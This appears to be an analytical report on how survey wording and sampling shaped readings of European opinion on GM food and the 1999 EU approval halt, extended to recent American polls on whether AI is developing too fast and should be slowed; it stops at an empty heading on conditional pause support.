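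The European figure of 53% opposed to GM food matches the simple average of the fifteen national figures, in which Luxembourg counts as much as Germany. Weighting the countries by population would give about 51%, a very slim majority even among people who had decided.

National percentages are also imprecise because they include only respondents who fell into one of the three groups. If that was about 45% of each country's 1,000 respondents, each percentage is based on some 450 people and has a margin of error of almost 5 points. Changes of less than about 6 points between 1996 and 1999 could therefore be due to chance.

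According to the Commission's release, support for GM crops showed moderate to large declines between 1996 and 1999 in every country except Spain and Austria. The release refers to "both GM crops" without naming a second item, which was presumably GM food. If so, it is wrong about Spain, where support for GM food fell from 80% in 1996 to 70% in 1999, according to the survey team's 2006 report. Spain can therefore be an exception only for crops. Austria was already the least supportive country in 1996, so it had less support to lose.

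Germany climbed from fourteenth to eighth place in the rankings while its support for GM crops was falling, because support fell further elsewhere. Greece dropped from fifth place to last. Gaskell suggests that an intensive Greek campaign, which included boycotts of GM food in supermarkets, may have been responsible.

The Netherlands and Finland had similar levels of support for GM food, but Dutch support depended much more on people who thought it risky. In Finland, 52% of the decided public supported GM food and saw no risk in it. In the Netherlands, only 21% did, while another 54% thought it risky but supported it anyway.

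### Recovery by 2002, with exceptions

According to the Commission's release, support after 1999 more or less levelled off in France and Germany and rose everywhere else except Italy, which saw a "10% decline". The release doesn't specify whether this means 10 percentage points or whether it refers to GM food. If both are the case, Italian support fell from about half of the decided public to about 40%.

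Scoop's *Research shows Euros more optimistic about biotech*, a New Zealand press release about the same survey, lists Italy, France and the Netherlands as the exceptions for GM food. This would help explain why the Netherlands, which had the highest support for GM food in 1999, was not among the countries in favour of it in 2002. A change of measure may also have contributed. The Commission described national publics as favourable or opposed "on average", and an average score can be negative even when supporters are a majority of the decided public.

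Even after the recovery, GM food was unpopular in most of the EU. In 2002, public opinion favoured it overall only in Spain, Portugal, Ireland and Finland, while it favoured GM crops in eight countries and opposed them in six. People judged the crops moderately useful and almost as risky as the food. Genetic testing and the cloning of human cells had support in every member state, and a majority of Europeans approved of using GM enzymes in washing powder.

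In 2002, 44% of respondents expected biotechnology to improve their lives, but this is weak evidence of their views on GM food. They could have been thinking of medical uses, which were popular throughout the period. The questions on crops and food gave governments better evidence of whether voters would accept GM maize.

### Usefulness, moral acceptability and risk

The survey researchers thought that people first considered whether a use of biotechnology was worthwhile, whereas supporters of GM food often put public resistance down to an exaggerated fear of risk. According to *Biotechnology and the European public*, people refused to accept the risks they saw when they also saw moral difficulties or no real benefit. Gaskell calls usefulness a precondition for support and says the first GM foods were weak in this respect.

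The group of supporters who accept risk is his best evidence. Among the decided public in 1999, 47% thought GM medicines risky and supported them, while 13% thought them risky and opposed them. More than three-quarters of the people who saw a risk were thus in favour:

$$\frac{47}{47+13}\approx 78\%.$$

For GM food the corresponding figures were 25% and 53%, so only about a third of those who saw a risk were in favour. Believing that a technology is risky evidently doesn't by itself determine whether people support it.

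This calculation leaves out people with unusual combinations of answers, who could have weakened the pattern. By definition, everyone in the two supporting groups found the use in question useful and morally acceptable, and every opponent found it neither. Still, if many Europeans had thought GM food useful and acceptable but too risky to encourage, more than 5% of them would have given that combination of answers.

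Approval and perceived usefulness went together in the survey, but that doesn't show that a more useful GM food would have gained more approval. People answered all four questions about a use together, and someone who already disliked the idea of GM food may have called it useless for that reason.

Gaskell gives another explanation for the difference between food and crops. He suggests that BSE, the cattle disease that had spread to people who ate infected beef, and other food scares had made Europeans sensitive about what they ate, and that the lack of labels denied them a choice. If he is right, people who were neutral about growing a modified plant could still object to eating it. He thinks food safety and choice mattered more to the wider public than the environmental issues that some campaigners emphasised. The average scores fit this explanation, but none of the four questions was about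 BSE or labels.

### Focus groups and the case against the survey

*Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (Marris, Wynne and colleagues, 2001), usually called PABE, was another project funded by the Commission. It questioned whether most Europeans were either for or against GMOs. The researchers held focus groups, in which a moderator guides a small number of people through an open discussion.

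The researchers chose group discussions because they thought a questionnaire tends to impose its writers' meanings of words such as "risk" and "trust", especially when the subject is new to people. In a discussion, people can decide for themselves what the subject is about, and others in the group can challenge them to explain what they mean.

The researchers recruited 55 groups, eleven each in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and held 70 two-hour sessions from September 1998 to the autumn of 1999. Each group had 6 to 11 members. They tried to exclude people who worked in farming, biotechnology or the media. Outside Germany, where the subject was already controversial, they told participants only that they would discuss changes in food.

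In the main version of the session, participants talked about food and farming for about half an hour before the moderator mentioned GMOs. The moderator then asked what the term brought to mind, read out a short definition and presented several GM crops one by one. In the last half-hour, participants responded to typical arguments from a regulator, a company and an environmental group.

Most participants were ambivalent, and many gave arguments both for and against GMOs. They wanted to know who needed these products, who would benefit, who had decided to develop them and who would be responsible if something went wrong. They assumed that nobody could predict every effect of a new technology, and they distrusted officials who denied this. They didn't demand a guarantee of safety.

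Participants knew little about genetics, but Marris and colleagues concluded that this didn't explain their worries. People relied mainly on what they knew of how companies and regulators had behaved. They saw BSE as a typical example of official conduct and expected the same with GMOs.

The researchers also interviewed at least 20 people in each country who had a professional role in the GMO debate, and many blamed opposition on ignorance. Their favourite evidence was a true-or-false question from the Eurobarometer: "Ordinary tomatoes do not contain genes, while genetically modified tomatoes do." In 1999, 35% of Europeans gave the correct answer (false), 35% gave the wrong one and 30% didn't know. Yet the researchers often heard that 70% of the public believed ordinary tomatoes had no genes.

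That claim treats doubt as false belief, and even the wrong answers and "don't knows" together come to only 65%. Right and wrong answers were also equally common, as one would expect if everyone who answered had guessed. Some people surely knew the answer and others were surely misinformed, but the question can't show that half of those who answered firmly believed something false about tomatoes.

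This was more a misuse of the survey than a fault in it. PABE cites the survey's coordinators, who said they meant the tomato question to pick up negative images of GMOs, not objective knowledge. It also cites their finding that there was no simple relation between what people knew and what they thought of GMOs.

Marris and colleagues fault the survey team more directly for its labels. The question on medicines was about putting human genes into bacteria, with insulin as the example, but it appeared in the graphs only as "medicines". Officials and companies could then conclude that the public would accept anything medical, including crops modified to produce drugs. The focus groups suggested otherwise, because participants generally preferred medical uses but also cared about whether a modified organism would be released into the environment and whether the drug was new. The Eurobarometer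 results can't contradict this, because the question on medicines didn't cover drug-producing crops.

Some of the survey's less publicised results support PABE's picture of ambivalence. In 1999, half of the sample answered further questions about GM food:

| Statement about GM food | Supporters who agree | Supporters who accept risk and agree | Opponents who agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| It threatens the natural order | 50% | 65% | 90% |
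| It is fundamentally unnatural, even if it has benefits | 57% | 67% | 92% |
| "I dread the idea" of it | 31% | 41% | 84% |

Half of the people who called GM food useful, safe, morally acceptable and worth encouraging also agreed that it threatened the natural order. Because all three statements are negative, a tendency to agree with whatever the interviewer read out may explain some of these answers. Even so, nearly a third of these supporters dreaded GM food, which suggests that many of their opinions were far from settled.

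PABE's conclusions also need some caution. The researchers acknowledge that the groups were not a representative sample, and in each of Germany and Spain they came from a single region. The project's original proposal already listed past untrustworthy behaviour by those in charge of risks as a possible influence, and the sessions ended with a discussion of arguments from a regulator, a company and a campaign group, so it isn't surprising that participants talked a great deal about institutions. They might have done so without encouragement, but this design can't show how much.

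The two studies appear to disagree about national differences. In their 2002 summary, Marris and colleagues report "overwhelming similarity" between the five countries, and no basic change in people's arguments during the year when the controversy grew in Britain and France. In the Eurobarometer, by contrast, support for GM food ranged from 14% to 75%.

Much of the disagreement is only apparent. Focus groups reveal which arguments people use, while surveys count how many people take each side. Spaniards and the French could share the same doubts and hopes but weigh them differently. PABE also didn't visit the countries at either extreme. Eurobarometer support was between 47% and 50% in three of the five countries it did visit, with Spain at 70% and France at 35%. PABE's sessions began two years after the 1996 wave, so they may have missed much of the change that the survey recorded.

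The researchers also disagreed about what might change people's minds. Gaskell and colleagues argued in 2003 that the British public was still open to persuasion. Times Higher Education's *EU study uncovers myths about public attitudes to biotechnology* reported that the PABE team expected public information campaigns to fail. Brian Wynne, who coordinated the project, told the publication that most people doubted GM crops met a need that could justify even a remote long-term risk. The survey team held a similar view, that people wouldn't accept a risk without a benefit, so both teams gave reasons to doubt that teaching people genetics would make GM food popular.

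The Commission still pointed to a lack of information. When it published the 2002 survey, ten months after the PABE report became public, the research commissioner Philippe Busquin spoke of a "perceived lack of scientific and other information" and said there was no ground for "unjustified fears and prejudice". *Sceptical public leads biotech companies to turn their backs on EU*, from the Commission's research news service CORDIS, presented the fears and prejudice as a finding about citizens. It also attributed a 76% fall in GM field trials since 1998 to public opposition. But the Commission's release had also listed uncertain laws and doubtful markets as causes, and had reported that public support rose in most countries during the last three of those years.

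PABE's criticism is strongest against headlines that divide Europeans into supporters and opponents of GMOs. By the survey team's own count, more than half of the public in 1999 fit neither group on GM food. The criticism is weaker against the trend from 1996 to 1999. If people had been guessing, their answers would have been distributed in much the same way in both years, and support for GM crops would not have fallen in thirteen of the fifteen countries. Europeans had become warier, even if many would have struggled to explain their answers. According to Scoop, the survey team warned against reading the 2002 results as a vote for or against GM food.

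## Whether opinion came before or after the European halt on GMO approvals

Support for GM food fell sharply between the Eurobarometer waves of 1996 and 1999, and the EU stopped approving new GMOs in the same period. The last approvals date from April and October 1998, and environment ministers made their declarations on approvals in June 1999. Interviewers did not ask about GM food again until November 1999. These two waves alone cannot show whether support fell before approvals stopped, between then and the declarations, or after the declarations. An older Eurobarometer question and several national polls narrow down the timing.

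### Falling optimism before the halt

The Eurobarometer had asked since 1991 whether biotechnology would improve people's lives, so three waves came before the halt. *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005* (Gaskell, Allansdottir and colleagues, 2006) gives the optimism index for each country. The table multiplies the index by 100 and uses simple averages across countries.

| Country | 1991 | 1993 | 1996 | 1999 |
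|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 26 | 28 | 17 | −1 |
| France | 56 | 45 | 46 | 25 |
| Greece | 70 | 47 | 22 | −33 |
| Italy | 65 | 65 | 54 | 21 |
| Luxembourg | 47 | 37 | 30 | 25 |
| **Average of these five** | **53** | **44** | **34** | **7** |
| **Average of the seven other states surveyed since 1991** | **55** | **48** | **41** | **32** |

Ministers from the five named countries declared in June 1999 that they would have new authorisations suspended. Public optimism about biotechnology had fallen in all five between 1991 and 1996, well before approvals stopped.

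The fall in optimism is weak evidence that the public demanded a halt, because the question covered medicines as well as food. Optimism also fell by 27 points in Britain and 25 in Germany over the same five years, more than in four of the five blocking states, but neither government joined the block.

### British polls between the two waves

The best evidence from the gap between the waves comes from Britain, where the polling company MORI asked the same question for two campaign groups, Greenpeace in December 1996 and GeneWatch in June 1998. MORI's *Public Attitudes Towards Genetic Engineering* reports both sets of results. Interviewers explained genetic engineering with examples such as larger pigs and pest-resistant grain. They said that supporters expected better products and more efficient production, while critics feared "immeasurable health and ecological risks". They then asked people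 for their opinion of developing and introducing such food.

Between MORI's polls in 1996 and 1998, opposition rose from 50% to 58%, and support fell from 31% to 22%. Strong opposition grew most, from 26% to 37%. With about 1,000 people in each sample, these changes are too large to put down to chance. However, MORI interviewed people by telephone for the first poll and at home for the second, which may account for part of the difference.

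A burst of publicity came too late to explain much of the rise. MORI conducted its 1998 interviews from 6 to 8 June. In *Counter Spun*, a column dated 9 June, Monbiot (1998) wrote that almost every British news outlet had taken up the threats from genetic engineering after a "royal intervention". He added that Monsanto, the American company behind the modified soya, had cancelled its publicists' leave for the past 24 hours. By his account, the coverage peaked as MORI was finishing its interviews.

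Monsanto's own pollster found the same trend. Stan Greenberg, who had also worked for Bill Clinton and Tony Blair, surveyed the British public for the company. Greenpeace obtained his report, which Monsanto confirmed was genuine. *Public rejects genetically modified food* (McCarthy, 1998) reports that the share who called foods with GM ingredients "unacceptable" rose from 35% in 1997 to 44% before the summer of 1998 and 51% after it. BioWorld, a biotechnology news service, puts the first figure at 38%, and dates the first survey to October 1997 and the last to September 1998.

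McCarthy quotes the answer but not the question, so Greenberg's percentages can't be compared directly with MORI's. Their agreement on direction is still persuasive because the sponsors had opposite interests. GeneWatch and Greenpeace stood to gain from high opposition, while Monsanto had paid Greenberg for private advice and had no reason to want its losses exaggerated. Between the second and third surveys, Monsanto spent £1 million on advertising to win people over.

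British opposition was therefore growing before the last plant approvals in October 1998, and well before the declarations of June 1999. The order is less clear for food, because the last food approvals came in April 1998, close to Greenberg's second survey.

MORI's 1998 poll also included a question about a halt. Interviewers told people that the French government had banned the growing of genetically engineered crops until there had been a public debate. They asked whether Britain should announce a similar ban until the impact "has been more fully assessed", and 77% agreed, 51% of them strongly. Since only 58% opposed GM food, at least

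$$77\% - 58\% = 19\%$$

of the public wanted a ban without being against the food.

The wording probably raised the figure, because interviewers gave no argument against a ban, cited a foreign government as an example, and asked people to agree or disagree. The example may also have been misleading. Greenpeace's *Consumers, Food Producers and Retailers Say “No!” to Genetically Engineered Products*, a campaign briefing, describes a two-year French moratorium on two crops, oilseed rape and sugar beet. Even with a generous allowance for these problems, a majority of Britons would probably have accepted a temporary halt to growing GM crops.

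The British government nevertheless signed neither of the June 1999 declarations. The environment minister, Michael Meacher, mentioned only one British statement on GMOs when he reported on the meeting to Parliament, and it concerned liability for damage (Hansard, 1999). Greenberg had found that 70% of the MPs he surveyed reacted positively to GM foods, a very different result from his survey of the public. Ministers did have information about public opinion. The Independent reported on a private MORI poll for the government in which only 35% of people trusted the government to make decisions on biotechnology for them.

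There is less evidence for the blocking states. The Independent described a MORI poll for Greenpeace of nearly 5,000 people in six countries, in which 59% opposed the development of GM food, with the French and Danes most strongly opposed. Opposition in Britain was 51%, which suggests that this was the international survey of December 1996 from which MORI took its British figures. If so, France and Denmark, both future blocking states, already had the strongest opposition of the six countries more than a year before the last food approval.

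The 1996 Eurobarometer counted only 20% of the whole public as opponents of GM food. Its definition of an opponent was much narrower than MORI's, which included anyone even slightly opposed. MORI's interviewers had also mentioned health risks just before asking the question. The two surveys give different figures for how many Europeans objected in 1996, but this doesn't affect the ranking of countries within MORI's poll.

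### Three groups of governments and their publics

According to the statements on eu.dk, five of the fifteen member states would block approvals, seven promised caution and three signed neither text. The milder text was stricter than its reputation, since its seven signatories intended "not to authorise the placing on the market of any GMOs" until these were shown not to harm health or the environment.

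The table compares each government with its public, using figures on support for GM food from Gaskell and colleagues. The percentages cover only people who count as decided under Gaskell's narrow definition, about half of those interviewed.

| Country | 1996 | 1999 | 2002 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Would block approvals (average)** | **53%** | **34%** | **35%** | **31%** |
| Denmark | 43% | 35% | 45% | 42% |
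| France | 54% | 35% | 30% | 29% |
| Greece | 49% | 19% | 24% | 12% |
| Italy | 61% | 49% | 40% | 54% |
| Luxembourg | 56% | 30% | 35% | 20% |
| **Promised caution (average)** | **62%** | **54%** | **60%** | **43%** |
| Austria | 31% | 30% | 47% | 25% |
| Belgium | 72% | 47% | 56% | 45% |
| Finland | 77% | 69% | 70% | 46% |
| Germany | 56% | 49% | 48% | 30% |
| Netherlands | 78% | 75% | 65% | 48% |
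| Spain | 80% | 70% | 74% | 74% |
| Sweden | 42% | 41% | 58% | 32% |
| **Signed neither (average)** | **71%** | **53%** | **67%** | **56%** |
| Ireland | 73% | 56% | 70% | 55% |
| Portugal | 72% | 55% | 68% | 65% |
| United Kingdom | 67% | 47% | 63% | 48% |

In 1996 the averages differed in the direction expected if governments followed public opinion, but the gap between the five blocking states and the other ten was only 12 points. Picking five of the fifteen countries at random would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in seven. By November 1999 the gap was 20 points, and a random pick would produce one at least that large about one time in fifty.

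The later figures fit the declarations better, but ministers could not have known them in June 1999. In the 1996 figures, supporters of GM food outnumbered opponents in France, Italy and Luxembourg. No Eurobarometer wave shows how much of the later fall in support had happened by June 1999, so it is unclear whether those three governments had majority support for their position at the time.

Several countries don't fit the pattern. Austria had the lowest support in 1996 and Sweden the second lowest, yet both signed the same milder statement as Spain, the Netherlands and Finland, where at least 69% of people with an opinion supported GM food in both 1996 and 1999. Italy joined the block with 49% support in 1999, slightly more than in Belgium and Britain, which did not join.

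Austria is less of an exception than it looks, because its government had already acted on its own. Greenpeace's briefing lists an Austrian ban on a modified maize, along with similar bans in Luxembourg and Greece. In *European Communities*, a study of the trade dispute over GMOs, Howse and Horn (2009) attribute such bans partly to a lack of public confidence in claims that the products were safe. A government could respond to its voters with a national ban and still sign the weaker of two texts in the Council.

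The groups of countries differ less clearly in how much support changed than in how high it was. Between 1996 and 1999, support fell by an average of 19 points in the blocking states and 18 points in Ireland, Portugal and Britain, whose governments signed no declaration. It fell by only 8 points in Denmark, a blocking state, but by 25 in Belgium.

### How five governments stopped approvals for fifteen countries

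A qualified majority in 1999 required 62 of the Council's 87 votes, which the member states shared out roughly by size. Any group with 26 votes could therefore prevent one. France and Italy had 10 votes each, Greece had 5, Denmark 3 and Luxembourg 2:

$$10+10+5+3+2=30.$$

With about a third of the votes, the five governments could block new GM products for the whole EU, including Spain, where 70% of the decided public supported GM food. Blocking took 26 votes, and the five would have had only 25 without Greece and 20 without Italy. Losing Italy would therefore have ended the block unless other sceptical governments, such as Austria and Sweden with 4 votes each, had joined it. Italians with a settled view were almost evenly divided.

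The five governments could prevent a majority, but if ministers failed to decide within three months, the Commission was legally required to adopt its proposal itself. The governments could therefore keep products off the market only while the Commission held back. InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law, summarises the WTO panel's finding that the five states, the Commission or both had prevented approvals. The Irish Times' *Genetic crop giants begin to feel the frost in Europe* had already described the Commission yielding to pressure from member states and promising to overhaul its rules.

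In April 2004 ministers again failed to agree, this time on Bt11 sweet corn, and the Commission approved it in May. The Council had also been divided at the time of the 1999 halt, so division alone does not explain the halt. Public opinion in the blocking states may help explain how their ministers voted, but the length of the halt also depended on the Commission, which was not elected and was waiting for new rules on labelling and traceability.

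### Support after 1999

Average support across the fifteen countries recovered from 47% to 53% in 2002, but the halt went on for more than another year. This is weak evidence against a link between opinion and the halt, because the European average is a poor measure of the pressure on the blocking governments. Average support in the blocking states rose by only about one point, as gains in Denmark, Greece and Luxembourg offset losses in France and Italy. In Ireland, Portugal and Britain, which had never joined the block, support rose by 14 points.

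British support may not have recovered as much as the Eurobarometer suggests. MORI's *GM Food Opposition Continues* puts support at 22% in 1998 and 14% in both February and June 2003. Among people who took a side, support fell from 28% to between 20% and 23%, whereas in the Eurobarometer British support rose from 47% in 1999 to 63% in 2002. Brown (2002) reported in May that another MORI poll for Greenpeace had found continued resistance. But support could have risen briefly and fallen again before MORI's 2003 polls, since it was back at 48% in the Eurobarometer by 2005.

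MORI found that opposition to GM food in Britain fell from 56% in February 2003 to 46% in June, as a government-sponsored public debate on GM was ending. Support did not rise over the same period, but the share who neither supported nor opposed GM food grew from 25% to 33%.

Approvals resumed in 2004, but between 2002 and 2005 support for GM food fell in thirteen of the fifteen countries, held steady in Spain and rose only in Italy. Average support across the fifteen was 42%, well below its level before the halt, although general optimism about biotechnology kept rising. Gaskell and colleagues found that the fall came mainly from a decline in the share of people who thought GM food risky but supported it anyway. They added that the new rules on approval and labelling seemed to have done little to reassure the public. Both groups of ministers had called for such rules in 1999 to restore confidence.

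Part of the fall may come from a change of wording. In 1999 interviewers spoke of "modern biotechnology" in food production. In 2005 they described food from plants or micro-organisms with altered genes, and mentioned disease resistance and faster growth. Wording affected optimism within the 2005 survey, which was 8 points higher in the half of the sample asked about "biotechnology" than in the half asked about "genetic engineering".

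In the 2010 wave, 61% of Europeans opposed the development of GM food and only 5% strongly supported it, according to a Greenpeace statement in GMWatch's *Eurobarometer* (2010). The 61% is a share of everyone interviewed, so it isn't comparable with the 2005 figure of 58%, which is a share of people who had decided. Opposition was higher among people who had heard of GM food before the interview (64%) than among those who had not (45%), which is evidence against the idea that familiarity would increase support. More than a million Europeans signed a petition that year for a freeze on new GM crops, but the Commission kept approving products.

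### Votes in the Council from 2004 to 2014

Once approvals resumed, ministers voted on them regularly, and their votes allow a more direct test of whether governments follow public opinion. Mühlböck and Tosun (2017), in *How EU member states have tried and failed to reach agreement*, analysed the positions governments took on authorisation requests between 2004 and 2014. Governments disagreed openly on GMOs, and many changed sides from one request to the next. Most other Council votes are useless for this test because nearly every government votes in favour.

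Mühlböck and Tosun found that ministers from countries where the public was more concerned about GMOs were less likely to vote for an authorisation, and the effect was statistically significant. Ministers from green parties were also more likely to vote against, while ministers from farmers' parties voted according to the structure of their country's agriculture. Hagemann, Hobolt and Wratil (2017), in *Government responsiveness in the European Union*, reached a similar conclusion about Council legislation in general and argued that governments respond to opinion because they face elections at home.

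A statistically significant effect is one that chance is unlikely to explain, but it can still be small. Causation can also run both ways, since a government that keeps voting against GMOs may make its public more worried about them. Governments that never changed their vote are hard to interpret. Austria, Greece and Luxembourg opposed every request and Finland supported every one, as public opinion in each country in 1999 would suggest, but their farming and politics may have favoured the same position throughout. Countries that changed their vote are more informative, though opinion may not explain every change. Mühlböck and Tosun mention gradual shifts in public opinion in France, but changes of government in Ireland.

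The votes had little effect on whether the products were approved. Ministers never reached a qualified majority for or against, partly because some countries abstained, so the Commission authorised the GMOs itself. By abstaining, a large country such as Germany could make a majority against a product harder to reach and then deny responsibility for the approval. Ministers could therefore respond to worried voters without blocking any products.

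The study also covers only the period from the end of the halt onward. Its findings make it more plausible that ministers considered public opinion in their countries in 1999, but circumstances were different then, and nobody has tested those earlier decisions with the same method.

### Food scares, newspapers, supermarkets and parties

BSE is the most common alternative explanation for the loss of support. The British government announced in March 1996 that the disease had probably spread to people, yet that year's Eurobarometer still found 61% of the decided public in favour of GM food. The scare therefore can't have turned opinion by itself, but it may have made people slower to believe later reassurances. edie's *Leaked memo shows “collapse of public support” for GM crops* quotes Greenberg's reports for Monsanto, which describe focus groups in which support fell when people heard that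 British food safety agencies had approved the seed.

Press coverage is a more plausible explanation for why opinion moved in so many countries at once. Gaskell describes how newspapers across Europe ran the same few photographs and much the same commentary after the cloned sheep Dolly was announced in February 1997. Within three days the articles had moved from cloning animals to eugenics and "designer babies". The timing fits, since this was shortly after the 1996 survey wave and more than a year before approvals stopped. But Dolly had nothing to do with food, and support for GM food barely changed in Sweden and Austria, whose newspapers presumably carried the same story.

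In Britain the heaviest press campaign came after Greenberg had found that half the public considered GM ingredients unacceptable. A UK Parliament study of coverage in the first half of 1999 looked closely at 10 to 21 February and found that several newspapers were campaigning on the subject. They may have hardened opposition in the months before the June declarations, but the cause was already popular when they took it up.

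Supermarkets both followed opinion and reinforced it. Iceland, a British frozen food chain, announced in 1998 that it would remove GM ingredients from its own products, and Gaskell writes that its competitors followed mainly to protect their market position. Members of his focus groups took the withdrawals as proof that they had been eating something unsafe. In September 1998 Greenberg interviewed managers at six British retailers and found them "very open to a moratorium", because it would spare them the decision. Companies with a commercial interest in a halt could press governments for one even where ministers ignored the polls. The British case weakens this argument, because British chains were among the first to act and their government still joined neither declaration.

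Party politics explains Italy better than opinion does. In June 1999, the Italian and French environment ministers, Edo Ronchi and Dominique Voynet, both belonged to green parties. Later Council votes suggest that green ministers oppose GMOs more often than others do, regardless of public opinion in their countries. However, Germany's environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, was also a Green and signed only the milder statement, while Denmark and Greece joined the block without any Greens in government. In Greece, support fell by 30 points in three years, so the unpopularity of GM food would have been clear to ministers even without a green party.

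## What polls on slowing or pausing AI have asked and found

In polls from 2026, between 59% and 71% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. In 2025, about two-thirds supported a temporary pause when pollsters attached a condition to it. Yet few Americans want to stop AI altogether, and most want the United States to develop it faster than China. Much of the apparent conflict between these results comes from differences in the questions asked.

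### Is AI developing too fast?

Between 17 and 23 February 2026, the Pew Research Center asked Americans whether AI was advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. Sixty-three percent said too quickly, 19% said about right and 2% said too slowly, while 16% were not sure (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026).

From 24 to 28 September, the AP-NORC Center asked 2,140 adults a similar question about the pace of AI development in the United States. The Associated Press runs the centre with NORC, which asked about hydrogen bomb tests in 1955. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. The Los Angeles Times, in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, reports that another 27% thought the pace was about right.

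The two headline figures are almost the same, but the other answers differ. AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%, so its interviewers probably didn't offer a "not sure" option. Pew did, and it counts "not sure" as an answer. In the notes to a June 2026 survey, Pew Research Center (2026) explains that when "not sure" is offered, "no answer" covers only people who skip or refuse the question.

Two more polls from 2026 show the same contrast. In a January Fox News poll of registered voters, 59% answered "too quickly", 33% "about right" and 6% "too slowly" (RealClearPolling, *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). YouGov polled the public for The Economist from 29 May to 1 June, and 65% answered "too quickly", 22% "about right" and 1% "too slowly" (YouGov, 2026). The remaining respondents in the table were not sure or gave no answer, and the last column excludes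 them.

| Poll (2026) | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Remainder | Too fast, decided public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | 59% | 33% | 6% | 2% | 60% |
| Pew, February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| Economist/YouGov, May–June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% |
| AP-NORC, September | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% | 65% |

In the two polls with many undecided people, fewer chose "about right" or "too slow", but the share who chose "too fast" was no lower. People without a firm view seem to pick the middle answer when they have no way to say that they are unsure. The calculation for the decided public in Pew's poll is

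$$\frac{63}{63+19+2}=75\%.$$

Compared with AP-NORC's 65%, this figure suggests that concern fell by 10 points between February and September, but the figures for the whole public show no change. The polls also differ in other ways. For example, Fox interviewed only registered voters. A pollster could isolate the effect of the "not sure" option by offering it to a random half of one sample. The Eurobarometer used a similar split in 2005 to test "biotechnology" against "genetic engineering".

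The highest figure of the year comes from an earlier Economist/YouGov poll. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported on 14 May that 71% thought AI was moving too fast. By the end of the month YouGov's figure was 65%. If the wording was the same both times, the 6-point drop just meets Page and Shapiro's threshold for counting a change in opinion. An unusual sample in early May would explain the drop equally well, especially since AP-NORC's September figure was so close to 65%.

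Thinking AI is progressing too fast also differs from thinking it is progressing faster than expected, though a headline about "the pace of AI" could refer to either. *Poll shows 71% of Americans think AI is progressing too quickly* (Çelebi, 2026) reports that 51% in the first May poll thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. At least 20% of the public (71 − 51) therefore thought AI was progressing too fast but did not think it was developing faster than they had expected. In March, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found that a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected.

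None of these questions mentioned what anyone should do about the pace. Journalists sometimes read a view about policy into the answers. RealClearPolling presents the Fox result as evidence that voters think AI is moving too fast for the government to regulate properly, but "too quickly" could equally mean too quickly for workers, schools or the respondent's own comfort.

### Should development slow down?

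The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an American think tank that favours a cautious approach to AI, commissioned an early poll on slowing AI development. YouGov interviewed 1,001 voters from 18 to 21 July 2023. According to Axios' *Exclusive poll*, 72% preferred to slow down the development of AI and 8% preferred to speed it up.

The gap is too wide for a politically lopsided sample to explain. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports that 47% of the respondents sided with Joe Biden and 42% with Donald Trump. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the results seemed to show "a divergence between elite opinion and popular opinion". But a preference for slowing down over speeding up doesn't show how much respondents want to slow development, or whether they want companies or the government to do it.

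TIME later reported AIPI's result on slowing down AI as 82% to 8%. According to the magazine, people wanted to slow down because AI might accidentally cause a catastrophe. If the poll question included that risk, the wording could explain why the figure is 10 points higher than in July 2023.

Other pollsters have asked people to agree or disagree with a statement about slowing down. In March 2026, 66% told the polling company Ipsos that the development of AI needed to slow down, according to Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), a list of polls from an American consumer campaign group. In the same survey, 76% felt that people needed to keep up with the advancement of AI. At least

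$$66\%+76\%-100\%=42\%$$

of the public accepted both statements. A person can dislike the pace of a technology and still feel obliged to keep up with it, so these answers are compatible. But the tendency to agree with an interviewer's statements would raise both figures.

Evidence from 2023 suggests that this tendency, or something like it, affects answers about AI. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports on the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which recruited about 1,100 American adults per wave from online panels. In one 2023 wave, 48.9% considered the pace of AI development too fast, 30.0% considered it fine, 2.5% too slow, and 18.6% were not sure. Yet about 71% supported public campaigns or government regulation to slow AI down.

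More people backed measures to slow AI than thought it was going too fast. Excluding the undecided raises the share who said "too fast" to 60%, still well below the 71% who backed slowing it. Some people may think AI's pace is fine but want to slow it anyway, perhaps as a precaution. More likely, many had no strong opinion and agreed because the statement they were given favoured slowing AI.

Researchers can guard against this by including a statement that takes the opposite position. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measures support for slowing AI with three statements, each rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Two support campaigns or regulation to slow AI. The third is "I oppose government regulation that slows down AI development", and the researchers reverse its score, so that 7 becomes 1, before averaging the three.

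This only partly solves the problem, because two of the three statements still point the same way. A person who strongly agreed with everything would score

$$\frac{7+7+1}{3}=5,$$

which is above the midpoint of 4 and would look like mild support for slowing AI. The same study's measure of support for banning advanced AI has no reversed statement, so this person would get the highest possible score on it.

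Some pollsters have asked people to choose between caution and speed. In the Axios Harris poll of May 2025, 77% said businesses should get AI right even if progress was slower, and 23% preferred fast progress despite possible errors, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). The figures add up to 100%, so unsure respondents either had to pick a side or were left out of the results. The choice was also uneven, since the cautious option said companies would get AI right while the fast one mentioned errors.

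Public Citizen reports that 80% of respondents to a 2025 Gallup survey wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly. That condition is a weaker test of support than it seems, because a majority of Americans already think AI is developing too fast and would hardly see slower development as a drawback. A question that mentioned delayed medical treatments, higher prices or a Chinese lead would test their support better.

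### Support for a pause with a condition

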